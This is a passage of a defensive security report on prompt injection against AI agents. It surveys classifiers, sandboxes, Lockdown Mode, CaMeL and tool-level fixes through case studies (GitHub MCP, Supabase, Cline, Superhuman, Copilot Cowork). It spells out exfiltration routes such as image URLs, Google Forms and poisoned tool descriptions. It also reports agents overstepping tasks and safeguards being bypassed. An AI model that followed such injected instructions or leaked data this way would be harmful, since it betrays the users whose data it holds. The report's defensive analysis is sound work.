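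Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the models or the classifier under test. Its scenarios were new to Anthropic, but they were a fixed set and so had the weakness that Nasr and colleagues identified. It also used its own simple browser connector, which lacked the safeguards in both companies' browser extensions. Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constant approvals but wanted more independent confirmation. He also pointed out that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the study of testers. Rehberger got past auto mode later in August.

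In other measurements, the classifier's miss rate was well above zero. In May Anthropic estimated that it let through about 17% of "overeager" actions, in which Claude oversteps its task without an attacker being involved. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and the classifier missed 12% of them. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public, and the miss rate fell to 7%. The revised classifier also caught about half of the previously missed attacks in a set that Apollo had kept back, so the improvement extended beyond the examples Anthropic had seen.

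Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Anthropic has since added "hard deny" rules, which forbid the classifier from ever approving actions such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. These rules are stricter than a judgement about what the user probably wanted, but they take effect only if the classifier recognises that an action is one they forbid.

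### Sandboxes and network limits

A sandbox restricts which files and network connections a program can use, and the operating system enforces those limits regardless of what the model has read. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files but write only inside the project folder, and it blocks network access by default. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use, because the agent no longer had to ask about actions within the limits.

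Cowork's users often cannot judge whether a shell command is safe, so Anthropic chose a stricter design. Commands run in a virtual machine that can access only the folders the user has selected, and the user's credentials stay outside it. An injected instruction can still damage the files in those folders. Anthropic also runs local MCP servers outside the virtual machine because some of them need to work with other programs on the computer, so connecting one can restore access that the virtual machine removed.

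In the Cowork theft, the limit worked exactly as specified but still let data out, because the proxy enforcing it checked only where each request was going. Anthropic concluded that allowing a domain means allowing every function on it, including uploads to a stranger's account. It added a proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts only requests carrying that machine's own session token, so an attacker's key no longer works. The check had to be inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't tell a Cowork request from any other customer's. Rehberger had suggested much the same fix.

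Attackers can exploit some platform flaws without involving the model. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported three ways to make Claude Code run an attacker's code before the user had agreed to trust a project. In the simplest case, Claude Code read the project's settings at startup, and those settings could contain commands. Anthropic changed Claude Code to process project settings only after the user accepts the trust prompt.

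Anthropic observes that standard components such as hypervisors held up across its products, while the parts it wrote itself failed. A vendor that responds to a vulnerability report with a new custom filter should therefore expect researchers to test that filter next. Isolation also makes oversight harder for customers, because a company's security software can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can export event logs afterwards, but these don't replace live monitoring.

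Network limits also cannot block an action that the product exists to perform. An agent that answers email needs to send email, so a sandbox that allows this also allows emails prompted by an injected instruction, unless something else restricts the recipient.

### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI offers network limits of this kind in ChatGPT through a setting called Lockdown Mode, which it launched for business, education and healthcare plans in February 2026 and began extending to personal accounts on 4 June. The mode limits browsing to pages that OpenAI has already stored, so no live request leaves the company's network. It turns off agent mode and deep research (which compiles reports from many web sources), and it stops ChatGPT from fetching images from the web or downloading files for analysis. Code that ChatGPT writes in Canvas, its editing workspace, can't use the network. On personal accounts,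 the mode also blocks both live access to outside services and changes made through connected apps when either conflicts with its protections.

Willison welcomed the design because it removes the outgoing connection, one of the three conditions for data theft. The design does not keep injected text away from the model, and OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, warns that instructions in a stored web page or an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong. The page also lists ways data might still leave, including enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features and newly discovered techniques. The mode has no effect on network access in Codex. In organisation-managed workspaces, it doesn't automatically turn off every app, so administrators have to decide which ones are safe. OpenAI advises them to allow an app to make changes only when they are confident that no attacker could see the result.

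Lockdown Mode is optional because it removes features that many people use ChatGPT for. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) says the mode is meant for a small group, such as executives and security teams, and is unnecessary for most users. OpenAI believes that people should be able to decide whether to accept the remaining risks, and it labels some network features "Elevated Risk" to inform that choice. Users can also turn the mode off for a single chat. These are reasonable grounds for making the mode optional, but it protects only the people who turn it on, so a data theft attack that works in ordinary ChatGPT still exploits a flaw in the product most people use.

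### CaMeL

Lockdown Mode takes tools away from the agent. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, leaves the tools in place and stops untrusted text from determining which ones the agent uses. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between a model that plans and a model that reads. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates CaMeL with a small task in which the agent reads a chat channel, finds Bob's email address and sends him a message about a meeting.

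1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. It has not seen any messages from the channel.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the messages.
3. The program passes the messages to a quarantined model, which has no tools, and asks it for an email address.
4. The interpreter stores the address with a label recording where it came from and who may read it. Anything derived from the address inherits the label.
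5. Before the message goes out, a policy written in ordinary code checks the tool, its inputs and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

An attacker who posts instructions in the channel cannot add a step, because the plan already exists and the model that wrote it never receives the post. This property is called control-flow integrity. The attacker may still get the quarantined model to return the wrong address, which is why CaMeL also needs the labels and policies. A policy can block sending anything to an address that came from untrusted text. But it would also block Bob's real address, which came from the same channel, and the task would then fail unless someone approved an exception.

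The planning model also has to prepare for results it will never see. If the user asks an agent to carry out whatever steps an email describes, the planning model can't write those steps without reading the email, which it isn't allowed to do.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL with five commercial models on 112 professional tasks that a lead agent delegates to specialised agents. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The tests used no policies on tool inputs, so the success rate might fall further in a deployment that needs them.

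Small models do much worse with CaMeL. Across the 15 open-weight models that Xu and colleagues tested, agents completed 59.4% of ordinary tasks without a defense and 24.9% with CaMeL. On one model, 68% of attempts ended without a runnable program. CaMeL raised token use from about 28,000 to 94,000 per task, partly because the models kept trying to repair faulty programs. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports a smaller increase with GPT-4o, where the median task needed 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens.

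In return, CaMeL let through only 20 of 13,935 attacks in Xu and colleagues' tests, and 17 of those were on a single small model. Three competing designs let through between 214 and 676. In those designs, the agent's own model writes the permissions or checklists that ordinary code enforces, so its mistakes can authorise an attack. When the model makes a mistake in a CaMeL program, the task usually fails.

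Xu and colleagues built CapLite to avoid relying on model-written rules. It commits to a list of changes before it reads any tool output, and it requires every recipient, amount and destination to appear in the user's own request. None of the same 13,935 attack attempts succeeded, and CapLite used fewer tokens than the undefended agent. But it completed only 28.1% of ordinary tasks, and it doesn't control what the agent writes in the body of a message.

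### Where CaMeL's guarantee stops

CaMeL was built for a single agent, and its guarantee does not hold when one protected agent delegates to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with a lead agent that fetched job applicants' details from a database and asked a second agent to send a summary to a colleague. The lead agent placed the summary, which contained an injection from the database, inside its instructions. The second agent treated those instructions as its user's, so its planning model processed the injection as a trusted request and the agent emailed the data to an outsider.

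They also proved that the problem arises whenever agents can use tool results in the instructions they write for other agents. An agent that reads untrusted text can pass it to an agent below, or return it to an agent above, which can send it back in the next instructions. Either way, the untrusted text influences a plan.

The repair by Peters-Gill and colleagues adds a separate channel for data and forbids any tool result from entering the instructions. In 949 attack cases per model, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% when CaMeL protected each agent separately, and never with the repair. The repair lowered task success on the professional tasks by about another three percentage points. GPT-5.5 blocked every attack even without CaMeL, but they caution that this may be because the benchmark's attacks are fixed.

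Agents that operate a computer through its screen are a harder case, because they normally look at the screen before each click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write branches in advance for situations such as a cookie notice appearing. The plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with five for AgentDojo tasks. The protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

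A deceptive page can lead the agent into a harmful branch that such a plan already contains, even though an attacker can't add new branches. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Policies on tool inputs do little to stop it, because a click at given coordinates might close a notice or open a malicious site. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) confirms that trusted planning alone does not prevent branch steering, and tests extra constraints on each branch.

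CaMeL's policies also look at one call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues added a check of the entire plan before it runs, using a logic that can describe sequences of events. One of their rules for payments is

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted)).

AG means "in every state on every possible path", so the rule forbids any plan that could send money when untrusted text has influenced the recipient or the amount. If a plan breaks a rule, the checker returns an example of the failure and the planning model tries again. The check can reject some safe plans because it simplifies loops, but it rejects unsafe ones before the agent calls any tool.

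A platform vendor could supply the interpreter and both models, but CaMeL also needs information from elsewhere. The planner needs a description of the format of each tool's results before it sees any, and Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add those descriptions before the agents performed acceptably. Someone also has to write the policies. Tallam and Miller (2025) warn in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that an organisation with hundreds of tools could end up with inconsistent rules that nobody audits as a whole. Tool makers have much of the necessary knowledge, such as which input names the recipient and which calls cannot be undone.

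## What the maker of a tool can close

Tool makers can change the tools themselves, as well as supply knowledge for CaMeL's policies. They control the permissions a tool uses, the arguments it accepts, the data it returns and its default settings. The limits they set apply no matter which model calls the tool or what that model has just read.

The maker cannot see why an agent calls the tool, because an MCP server does not ordinarily receive the user's request, the application's instructions to the model, or a list of the other tools connected to the same agent.

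Reports about tools therefore describe two different problems. Sometimes the tool handles the model's output in a way that a careful programmer would not handle any input, and the tool's maker can fix that without anyone else's help. In other cases the tool was built to handle each of the calls, and only their combination does harm.

### Tools that run or obey whatever the model writes

Langroid, a Python framework for building LLM applications, had a flaw of the simpler kind, CVE-2025-46725. According to Ma and colleagues, one of Langroid's document-answering agents had the model fill in a query plan with a field for a calculation. Langroid passed that field to `pandas.eval()`, which evaluates text as an expression. An attacker who could influence the model could get a malicious expression into the field and perhaps take over the machine.

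The unsafe step is the call to the evaluator. The model's susceptibility to prompt injection mattered only because Langroid treated the model's output as code. A programmer who treated that output like text from an anonymous visitor would have looked for another way to do the arithmetic.

A second Langroid agent, TableChatAgent, had a similar weakness. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-46724* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, version 0.53.15 began sanitising the agent's input by default against the most common attacks, and the developers added warnings to the documentation. But the agent still evaluated expressions, so its security depended on the filter. In February 2026 GitLab's *CVE-2026-25481* (2026) described a bypass that worked in versions up to 0.59.31 and again let an attacker run code. The next version fixed it.

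The developers of LlamaIndex, another library for LLM applications, put their check in a better place, inside the database engine. Their software ran SQL written by the model on SQLite, a small database engine, and a hostile query could create files on the computer. The patch uses SQLite's own authoriser, which allows or denies each action a query would perform, so the wording of the query no longer matters. The patch blocks queries from attaching another database file but still allows legitimate reads. When Ma and colleagues gave an AI coding agent the same flaw to fix, the agent instead blocked dangerous keywords, which also rejected harmless queries containing a name such as "attach".

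The arguments a model passes to a tool can be as dangerous as code. The MCP server mcp-markdownify-server converts documents and web pages to Markdown, a simple text format. OSV's *CVE-2025-5273* (2025) records that in versions before 1.0.0, the server's `get-markdown-file` tool could read any file on the computer running it. An injected instruction only had to get the model to ask for a sensitive file. The maker can tell without knowing the user's intentions that a Markdown reader should not open a file of login keys. The usual fix is to work out where the requested path really leads and refuse anything outside an approved folder.

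These repairs are ordinary but not always small. Ma and colleagues found that developers' patches changed a median of 43 lines for flaws that attackers could exploit only through the model, compared with 14 for other flaws in LLM software. They also tried to automate the repairs by pairing five repair agents with four models. The agents fixed 25.8% of the flaws that depend on the model, and no pairing fixed more than two of the seven in which the model chooses a tool or fills in its inputs. The most common failure was a patch that kept the software working but didn't stop the attack. The newest OpenAI model in the test was GPT-5.2-Codex, so current agents may well do better.

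### The GitHub MCP server: every call was legitimate

An agent using GitHub's MCP server can read a user's private repositories, read the issues (bug reports and requests) that strangers file on public ones, and open pull requests, which propose changes to a project.

*GitHub MCP Exploited*, published by the security company Invariant Labs on 26 May 2025, shows how those abilities combine. The demonstration used an account with one public repository, containing a Pac-Man game, and several private ones. An attacker put instructions for an agent in an issue filed on the game. The account's owner then asked Claude Desktop, connected to GitHub's server, to look at the project's open issues. The agent read the issue, fetched information from the private repositories and put it into a pull request on the public one, where anybody could read it. The leaked details included the names of private projects,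 the owner's salary and their plan to move to South America.

The model was Claude 4 Opus, which was very new at the time. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs pointed out that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

The server is designed to read issues, read private files and open pull requests, and the owner's credentials permitted all three. Invariant Labs concluded that the server's code was not at fault and that GitHub could not fix the problem alone by patching the server. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* also reported that the demonstration used no bug in the server, which can reach private data because it works on the user's account.

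The first of those conclusions seems right, but the second is too strong, as Invariant Labs' own remedy suggests. The company proposed a rule limiting an agent to one repository per session, and enforced it by comparing the owner and repository named in successive calls. GitHub's server receives the same names, so it could apply much the same rule if it tracked which calls belonged to one session.

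A compulsory rule would block some legitimate work, because the server could not determine whether a user had a good reason to work on two repositories in one afternoon. It also would not stop an agent from reading a private repository through GitHub's server and sending the contents out through another company's tool. Invariant Labs had a commercial reason to place the fix outside the server, since it was promoting a product that enforces such rules there. Even if GitHub could supply part of a fix, that would not settle whether it owed its users one.

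### What GitHub changed

GitHub supplied parts of a fix at several points along the attack path. In August, GitHub (2025) announced that it would inspect tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. This can stop credentials from leaking, but it would not have caught the salary, which looks like any other number.

In December, GitHub (2025) began removing hidden text from issues and pull requests by default, including invisible characters, unsafe HTML and text hidden in code blocks. A maintainer who looks at an issue is now more likely to see the text that the model receives. But an attacker can still inject instructions by writing them in ordinary visible sentences.

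The same release introduced lockdown mode, which closes part of the path. For each item in a public repository, the server checks whether the author has push access (permission to change the code). If the author doesn't, the server returns an error for an issue or pull request and drops a comment, review or linked sub-issue. Lockdown mode would have kept the issue in Invariant Labs' demonstration from reaching the model, however it was worded.

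Lockdown mode was still optional as of version 1.4.0 (June 2026). That version's README lists seven read operations that the mode affects (GitHub, 2026). Reading the changes in a pull request is not among them, so a deployer who relies on lockdown should check how the server treats operations that are not on the list.

Lockdown mode also removes much of what people want from the agent. In the demonstration, the owner asked about open issues on a public project, and on a popular project many of those come from outsiders. In its guidance for Agentic Workflows, a related product that runs agents in a repository's automation, GitHub advised that workflows with suitable safety controls could leave lockdown off for jobs such as sorting issues and detecting spam, which require reading what strangers wrote.

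Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) reports a further limit, found in an August 2026 test on a public repository where the tester was not a collaborator. The server refused an outsider's issue, as intended, but it also refused one whose author should have had push access. The error message indicated that the tester's token lacked permission to look up the author's access. Refusing issues when the author's access can't be confirmed is safer than allowing them, but it makes lockdown useful mainly to people working on their own projects.

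Lockdown mode had a vulnerability of its own. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644 · Github · Github Mcp Server* (2026) reports that in versions 0.22.0 to 1.1.1, when several people used one server over HTTP, the server ran every user's lockdown checks with the credentials of whoever had logged in first.

GitHub has since replaced the on/off switch in Agentic Workflows with a setting called `min-integrity`, a change that GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) dates to 19 March 2026. The lockdown option in the MCP server itself remained. According to GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, a maintainer can restrict an agent to material already merged into the project, admit anything from owners and collaborators, or admit material from outside contributors as well. Software between GitHub and the model removes whatever falls below the chosen level.

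A maintainer can also approve a single issue from a stranger by adding a label or, if the workflow allows it, an emoji reaction. This restores some of the work that lockdown made impossible, but a person has to read the issue first. The defence then depends partly on that person's judgement, and an attacker who takes over a maintainer's account can approve issues too.

All of this governs what the agent reads. GitHub Next acknowledges that the system labels data from private repositories but does not yet prevent that data from leaking into other repositories. In July 2026 the security company Noma Security disclosed an attack called GitLost. A public issue steered a workflow that could read other repositories and post a public comment, according to Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection*.

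A deployer can also stop an agent from publishing data through the MCP server by running the server in read-only mode. By default, version 1.4.0 offers an agent 41 tools, 16 of which can change something on GitHub. Read-only mode removes those 16, including the one that opens pull requests, so the agent in Invariant Labs' demonstration could not have leaked the data through a pull request. It could still have read the malicious issue and the private repositories.

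Users can also enable tools one by one. Apart from any security benefit, this makes the agent cheaper and faster, because the text the model works from contains fewer tool descriptions. GitHub found that loading only three to ten of the most used tools cut the space those descriptions take up by roughly 60 to 90%.

### Supabase: warning the model and restricting the tool

Supabase provides databases for applications, and its MCP server lets a developer's agent query and change them. In mid-2025 the security company General Analysis demonstrated an attack through records that an application's customers can write. A developer using the coding program Cursor asked the agent to read such records. One record contained instructions to fetch private data and write it back where the customer could see it. Willison (2025) noted that a single server again gave the agent private data, text from an outsider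 and a way to send the data out.

Supabase replied in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), stressing that nobody had reported a customer losing data this way. It also said that the server does not bypass row-level security, the database rules that decide which rows each user may see. That is true but not very reassuring, because the agent had higher privileges than customers do and was not bound by the rules that restrict them.

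Supabase had already wrapped query results in text telling the model not to follow commands found in the data, and had tested the wrapping on weaker models, which fall for injections more easily. It had also experimented with classifiers. By September 2025 the company had concluded that these measures "reduced risk but did not eliminate it". Supabase still wraps SQL results and warns users that the wrapping is not foolproof. If the model follows an injected instruction, the server will run the query the model sends next.

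The company's other measures limit what the server will do:

- read-only mode, which runs every query as a database user that cannot write and switches off the other tools that make changes;
- project scope, which confines the server to one project instead of every project in the organisation;
- feature groups, which let the developer switch off whole sets of tools.

Counting the tools in Supabase's README shows how much each setting removes. The rows of the table are cumulative.

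| Setting | Tools the agent can call | Tools that can change something | What an injected call could still read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 29 | 11 | Databases, logs and function code in every project |
| One project only | 20 | 8 | The same, in one project |
| Read-only as well | 13 | 0 | The same, in one project |
| Only the database and documentation groups as well | 5 | 0 | That project's database |

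With the default settings, an injected call could pause a project, alter a database's structure, deploy new code or delete a development branch. Project scope removes the nine account tools, three of which make changes, and blocks access to the organisation's other data. Read-only mode then removes seven more tools and prevents `execute_sql`, which runs database queries, from writing. That stops the attack General Analysis used, because the agent can no longer copy private data into a record the attacker can see.

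The last step removes eight tools but adds limited protection. Logs and the source code of functions are worth protecting, but most of an application's private data is in its database, which `execute_sql` can still read. A reviewer should therefore check what the remaining tools can reach rather than rely on how few there are. If the developer has also connected a mail sender or a browser, the agent may still be able to send out what it reads, and Supabase's server cannot detect that other tool.

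Supabase most strongly advises developers to keep private data away from an agent by connecting it to a development database or anonymised records, never to production data. The company admits that many people who build applications by instructing an AI have no separate development database and work directly on the live one, so following this advice would mean changing how they build software. For developers who must connect real data, Supabase recommends read-only mode.

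Supabase recommends read-only mode and project scope to everyone, and the server address that its dashboard generates includes both settings. Someone who copies the bare address from elsewhere gets all 29 tools and access to every project. Supabase could make the bare address read-only, so that developers have to ask for write access. When it published its reply in September 2025, users or other companies ran the server. Supabase now also hosts a version, where it could change the default for all users at once. Some of them would object, since many developers connect an agent so that it can build the database for them.

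The credentials are also broader than necessary. A developer whose client requires a manually created login application must grant that application write access to every available scope, even if the agent will only read. Supabase says it will add finer scopes. Until then, such an agent's read-only limit depends on a setting in the server's address, because the credential itself allows writes.

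## What the application builder and deployer can close

Supabase's server cannot detect a mail sender connected to the same agent, but the developer who connected both can. When an attack path runs through tools from two makers, whoever connected them is often responsible for closing it.

PromptArmor's *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications* describes a company that connects its agent to Confluence, where staff keep internal articles, and to Zendesk, where it answers customers' support tickets. A customer can file a ticket with hidden instructions that may lead the agent to look up a confidential article and post it as the reply. Neither product has malfunctioned, but the company could close this path by giving the ticket agent only articles written for customers.

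Builders also have to consider what the application could do before anyone added a connector. Web search brings in text written by strangers and sends search terms to another company's server, so even a tool described as "read-only" can leak private data.

Connectors also change after someone has approved them. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* tracked the two products' connectors for six weeks and found new tools, wider permissions and new write actions. A deployer's review therefore goes out of date, although the nine-minute figure is an average across all the connectors and PromptArmor sells software that monitors them. ChatGPT's workspace settings let administrators decide in advance whether an approved app's new actions become available automatically.

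### Leaving out a source or a tool

An agent can't follow instructions in an email it never receives. By July 2026 Microsoft had released a preview of a rule that keeps email from outside an organisation away from Microsoft 365 Copilot, its workplace assistant. Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) tested the rule and found that external messages stayed in the inbox, but Copilot could not find or use them. The rule also covers old messages, so Copilot may answer the same question differently after an administrator turns the rule on.

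ReLeak is a later set of three attacks discovered by Cato AI Labs. In each, a stranger's email waited in the inbox until Copilot retrieved it for an ordinary request. Data then left through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that Microsoft patched them on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, and that Cato knew of no real-world use of them. The email rule should have stopped all three at the first step, although this is an inference from how they worked, not a test result.

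The rule blocks useful mail from customers and partners and treats some sister companies as outsiders. Office 365 for IT Pros suggests limiting the rule to likely targets, such as executives. The rule does not cover other sources, including web pages and shared documents.

Administrators can remove the other conditions for data theft. PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026) recommends excluding sensitive document sites from Copilot and blocking plugins that can write to outside services.

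### Separate credentials: the Cline case

If an agent has to read text from strangers, the next strongest control is to separate that work from other tasks, so that the agent can't reach credentials it doesn't need. Cline, an open-source AI coding tool with about five million installs, had done only part of this.

On 21 December 2025 Cline's maintainers added a Claude-based agent to sort issues filed on its GitHub repository. The agent ran in GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs. Anyone with a GitHub account could start it by opening an issue, and it could run shell commands. It had permission to read the code but not to change it. But Cline's *Post-mortem* explains that the agent's job shared a cache, a store of files that speeds up later jobs, with the job that published nightly test releases. An attacker who got the agent to run code could tamper with the cache, and the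 nightly job, which held Cline's publishing credentials, would then load the altered files.

In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan describes testing the first step on a copy of the repository. Claude Opus 4.5 followed the injected instruction in every attempt, even though it had the lowest attack success rate in Gray Swan's contest. A good average score did not protect this deployment.

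Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email, then tried three more times to reach Cline. Nobody dealt with the report until he published it on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. But staff deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes JavaScript packages, and left the exposed one active. The page they used to check their work showed no active tokens. The next day Khan forwarded an anonymous message from someone claiming to have working credentials, and Cline replied that it had revoked them all.

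On 17 February someone used the remaining token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. It installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, on the computers of people who updated. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the version was available for about eight hours. Cline found no other change to the package and no theft of user data, but the intruder could have installed something more harmful.

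It isn't certain that the intruder got the token through the issue-sorting agent. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) attributes the release to the same flaw, while Khan only presumes this. He found failed nightly jobs from 31 January to 3 February that showed signs of cache tampering, but could not establish how the tampering began. If the intruder stole the token then, acting on the January report would probably have prevented the theft, and Khan's publication did not cause it.

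The path that Khan reported depended on several settings, each of which Cline could have changed.

| Link in the path | Change that would have broken it | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Any GitHub user could start the agent | Accept issues only from people with write access | Most of the agent's usefulness, since outsiders file issues too |
| The agent could run shell commands | Limit it to reading files and handling issues | Little, for a job that sorts issues |
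| The sorting and release jobs shared a cache | Stop release jobs from using the cache | A few minutes per release |
| Nightly credentials could also publish ordinary releases | Publish nightly versions under a separate package and account | Some extra administration |
| The exposed token remained valid | Use short-lived credentials issued to the release job | A one-time change to the release process |

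Separate credentials for nightly releases would have protected users of ordinary releases, but not people who installed nightly versions. With short-lived credentials, a token stolen in early February would have expired by the 17th, but an attacker inside the release job could still have published something while the job ran.

Removing the shell looks like the best single change because it would have stopped the attack early without making the agent useless. Cline wrote that giving a model a shell in such a job is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". It has removed the agent, stopped using caches in jobs that hold publishing credentials, and adopted short-lived credentials for npm. No setting could have made up for the unanswered report. Cline says it is establishing a formal process with response deadlines.

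### Limiting outgoing traffic

If an agent needs both private data and text from strangers, the builder can restrict where the agent sends requests. Superhuman Mail, an email program with an AI assistant, had no such restriction on web browsing. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes how an injected instruction could make the assistant put text from the user's inbox into a URL on an attacker's site and request that URL, which would send the text to the attacker.

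A network limit has to cover every service that makes requests for the agent. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which works across a user's email, messages and files, runs in a sandbox that is supposed to block network access. (It is a separate product from Anthropic's Claude Cowork, although it mainly uses Claude models.) But a file-copying service outside the sandbox had internet access and accepted addresses supplied from inside it. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* shows that malicious code could use this service to exchange data with an attacker's server, even after the user pressed stop. PromptArmor reported this on 24 June 2026, and Microsoft confirmed on 19 August that it had mitigated the flaw.

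Customers couldn't repair that service because Microsoft runs it. Microsoft documents settings that let administrators turn off Cowork's web browsing or restrict the sites it visits, but the attack didn't go through the browser. Customers did have some control over how the malicious code got in, because it arrived in a skill (a set of instructions and scripts) that a user had found online and uploaded. Microsoft doesn't validate users' own skills, so PromptArmor recommends that an administrator review each one before anybody uses it.

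### How displaying an image or link sends data out

Displaying the model's answer can also leak data. If an injected instruction makes the model put private data in an image's URL, the user's browser sends that data when it requests the image. The user doesn't have to click anything, and the image can be as small as one pixel.

A link works in much the same way, but the user normally has to click it. Some messaging programs fetch a preview of each link automatically, so no click is needed.

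Superhuman had a defence against this, a content security policy, which tells the browser where a page may load material from. The policy blocked unknown sites but allowed images from `docs.google.com`, which also hosts Google Forms. A form there can record data contained in a requested address, so the attacker could collect a victim's emails as form responses. The user only had to ask for a summary of recent mail while the attacker's message was in the inbox, even unopened. PromptArmor obtained the full text of several emails in one answer and parts of more than 40 in another test.

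PromptArmor reported the problem on Friday 5 December 2025. Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features on Monday and deployed a first patch on Tuesday. It later released patches for other products and additional findings, the last on 11 January 2026, the day before publication. Disabling the features first was sensible because it protected users while the company looked for the same weakness elsewhere. Superhuman Go, its newer agent, could leak data through images from an attacker's own site.

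The route through Google Forms also worked against OpenAI's Codex. PromptArmor reported it in April 2026, and OpenAI has since fixed it. A builder who permits a large domain has to consider everything strangers can do there, as Anthropic had to with its own API.

For a similar flaw in the workplace program Notion, PromptArmor (2026) recommended turning off automatic loading of external images, applying a strict content security policy, and ensuring that Notion's own image server could not redirect requests to other sites. Turning off automatic loading is the strongest of these measures because it doesn't require a perfect list of safe sites, but users lose images they may want.

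### Copilot Cowork's messages to its own user

Microsoft had a harder problem in Copilot Cowork because the agent wrote the message in one product and the user opened it in another. Microsoft says Cowork asks permission before sending an email or Teams message. In May 2026, PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that Cowork did not ask when the recipient was the user, and that users had no setting to change this.

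Even a message to oneself could leak data, because these messages could contain outside images. When the user opened one in Teams or Outlook, the program requested the image and sent the attacker whatever the agent had put in the image's address. PromptArmor used this to steal download links that worked for anyone who had them, and the attack succeeded in all five trials. The same injection also worked with Claude Opus 4.7 selected, and that model found more documents to leak than the model Cowork chose automatically.

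Superhuman could narrow the policy in its own software, but a company using Copilot Cowork could not change the approval exception or how Teams and Outlook displayed the message. Its administrators could block downloads from selected SharePoint sites, where Microsoft 365 keeps shared documents, to keep the agent from getting the download links. But users could then no longer print or sync those files, or open them in Word or Excel. Other text the agent had read could presumably still leak through an image address.

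Microsoft could have required users to approve messages that Cowork sends them, or blocked external images in messages that Cowork writes. Blocking images would have been the better fix, because people have little reason to refuse a message to themselves. PromptArmor found that Cowork's activity display did not show the malicious content even when the user expanded it.

PromptArmor presented the attack as a risk of the product's design rather than a specific bug, and observed that the agent's intended capabilities are benign "in isolation". Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork* tells users, "You are responsible for actions Copilot takes on your behalf." Holding users responsible is hard to justify when they had no chance to refuse the action.

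### Approvals and logs

Users approve almost everything they are asked to, so a builder should save approval prompts for actions that cannot be undone, such as sending data outside the company or deleting records. Each approval prompt should also show the full action. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork common questions* describes previews of emails and Teams posts, and a "Don't ask again" option that skips similar prompts for the rest of the conversation. PromptArmor advises organisations to prohibit that option for actions that change or send something. Scheduled tasks need stricter limits because nobody may be present to stop them.

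Logs help a deployer discover an attack and work out what it affected, though they don't stop it. After the unauthorised release, Cline compared its published packages with its source code and found no other tampering. But the failed nightly jobs had been visible in its build records for about a week before Khan published, and it was Khan who drew attention to them. Somebody has to read the logs, and they have to include the content of what the agent sent.

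Cline's staff now also test whether a revoked credential still works instead of relying on a management page.

### What the MCP client protects against

Someone who connects an MCP server also depends on the client that passes the server's tool descriptions to the model. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, compared how seven clients handled tool poisoning in November 2025. In this attack, a malicious server puts instructions in the description of an apparently ordinary tool. The model may follow these instructions without reading an email or web page from the attacker.

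The researchers connected each client to their own malicious server and made a harmless request, such as adding two numbers. The four poisoned descriptions were written to make the agent read private files, record the user's activity, display a deceptive link, or download and run a script. The researchers graded each result as safe, partial (the attack ran, but with warnings or limits) or unsafe, and also rated six protections.

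| Client | Safe / partial / unsafe | Checks descriptions | Shows tool inputs | Detects injection | Warns user | Sandbox | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | 3 / 1 / 0 | No | Partly | Through the model | Yes | Unknown | Partial |
| Claude Code | 3 / 1 / 0 | No | Partly | No | Partly | Possible | Unknown |
| Cursor | 0 / 0 / 4 | No | Poorly | No | No | Possible | No |
| Cline | 3 / 0 / 1 | Partly | Well | By pattern | Yes | No | Yes |
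| Continue | 3 / 1 / 0 | No | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partial |
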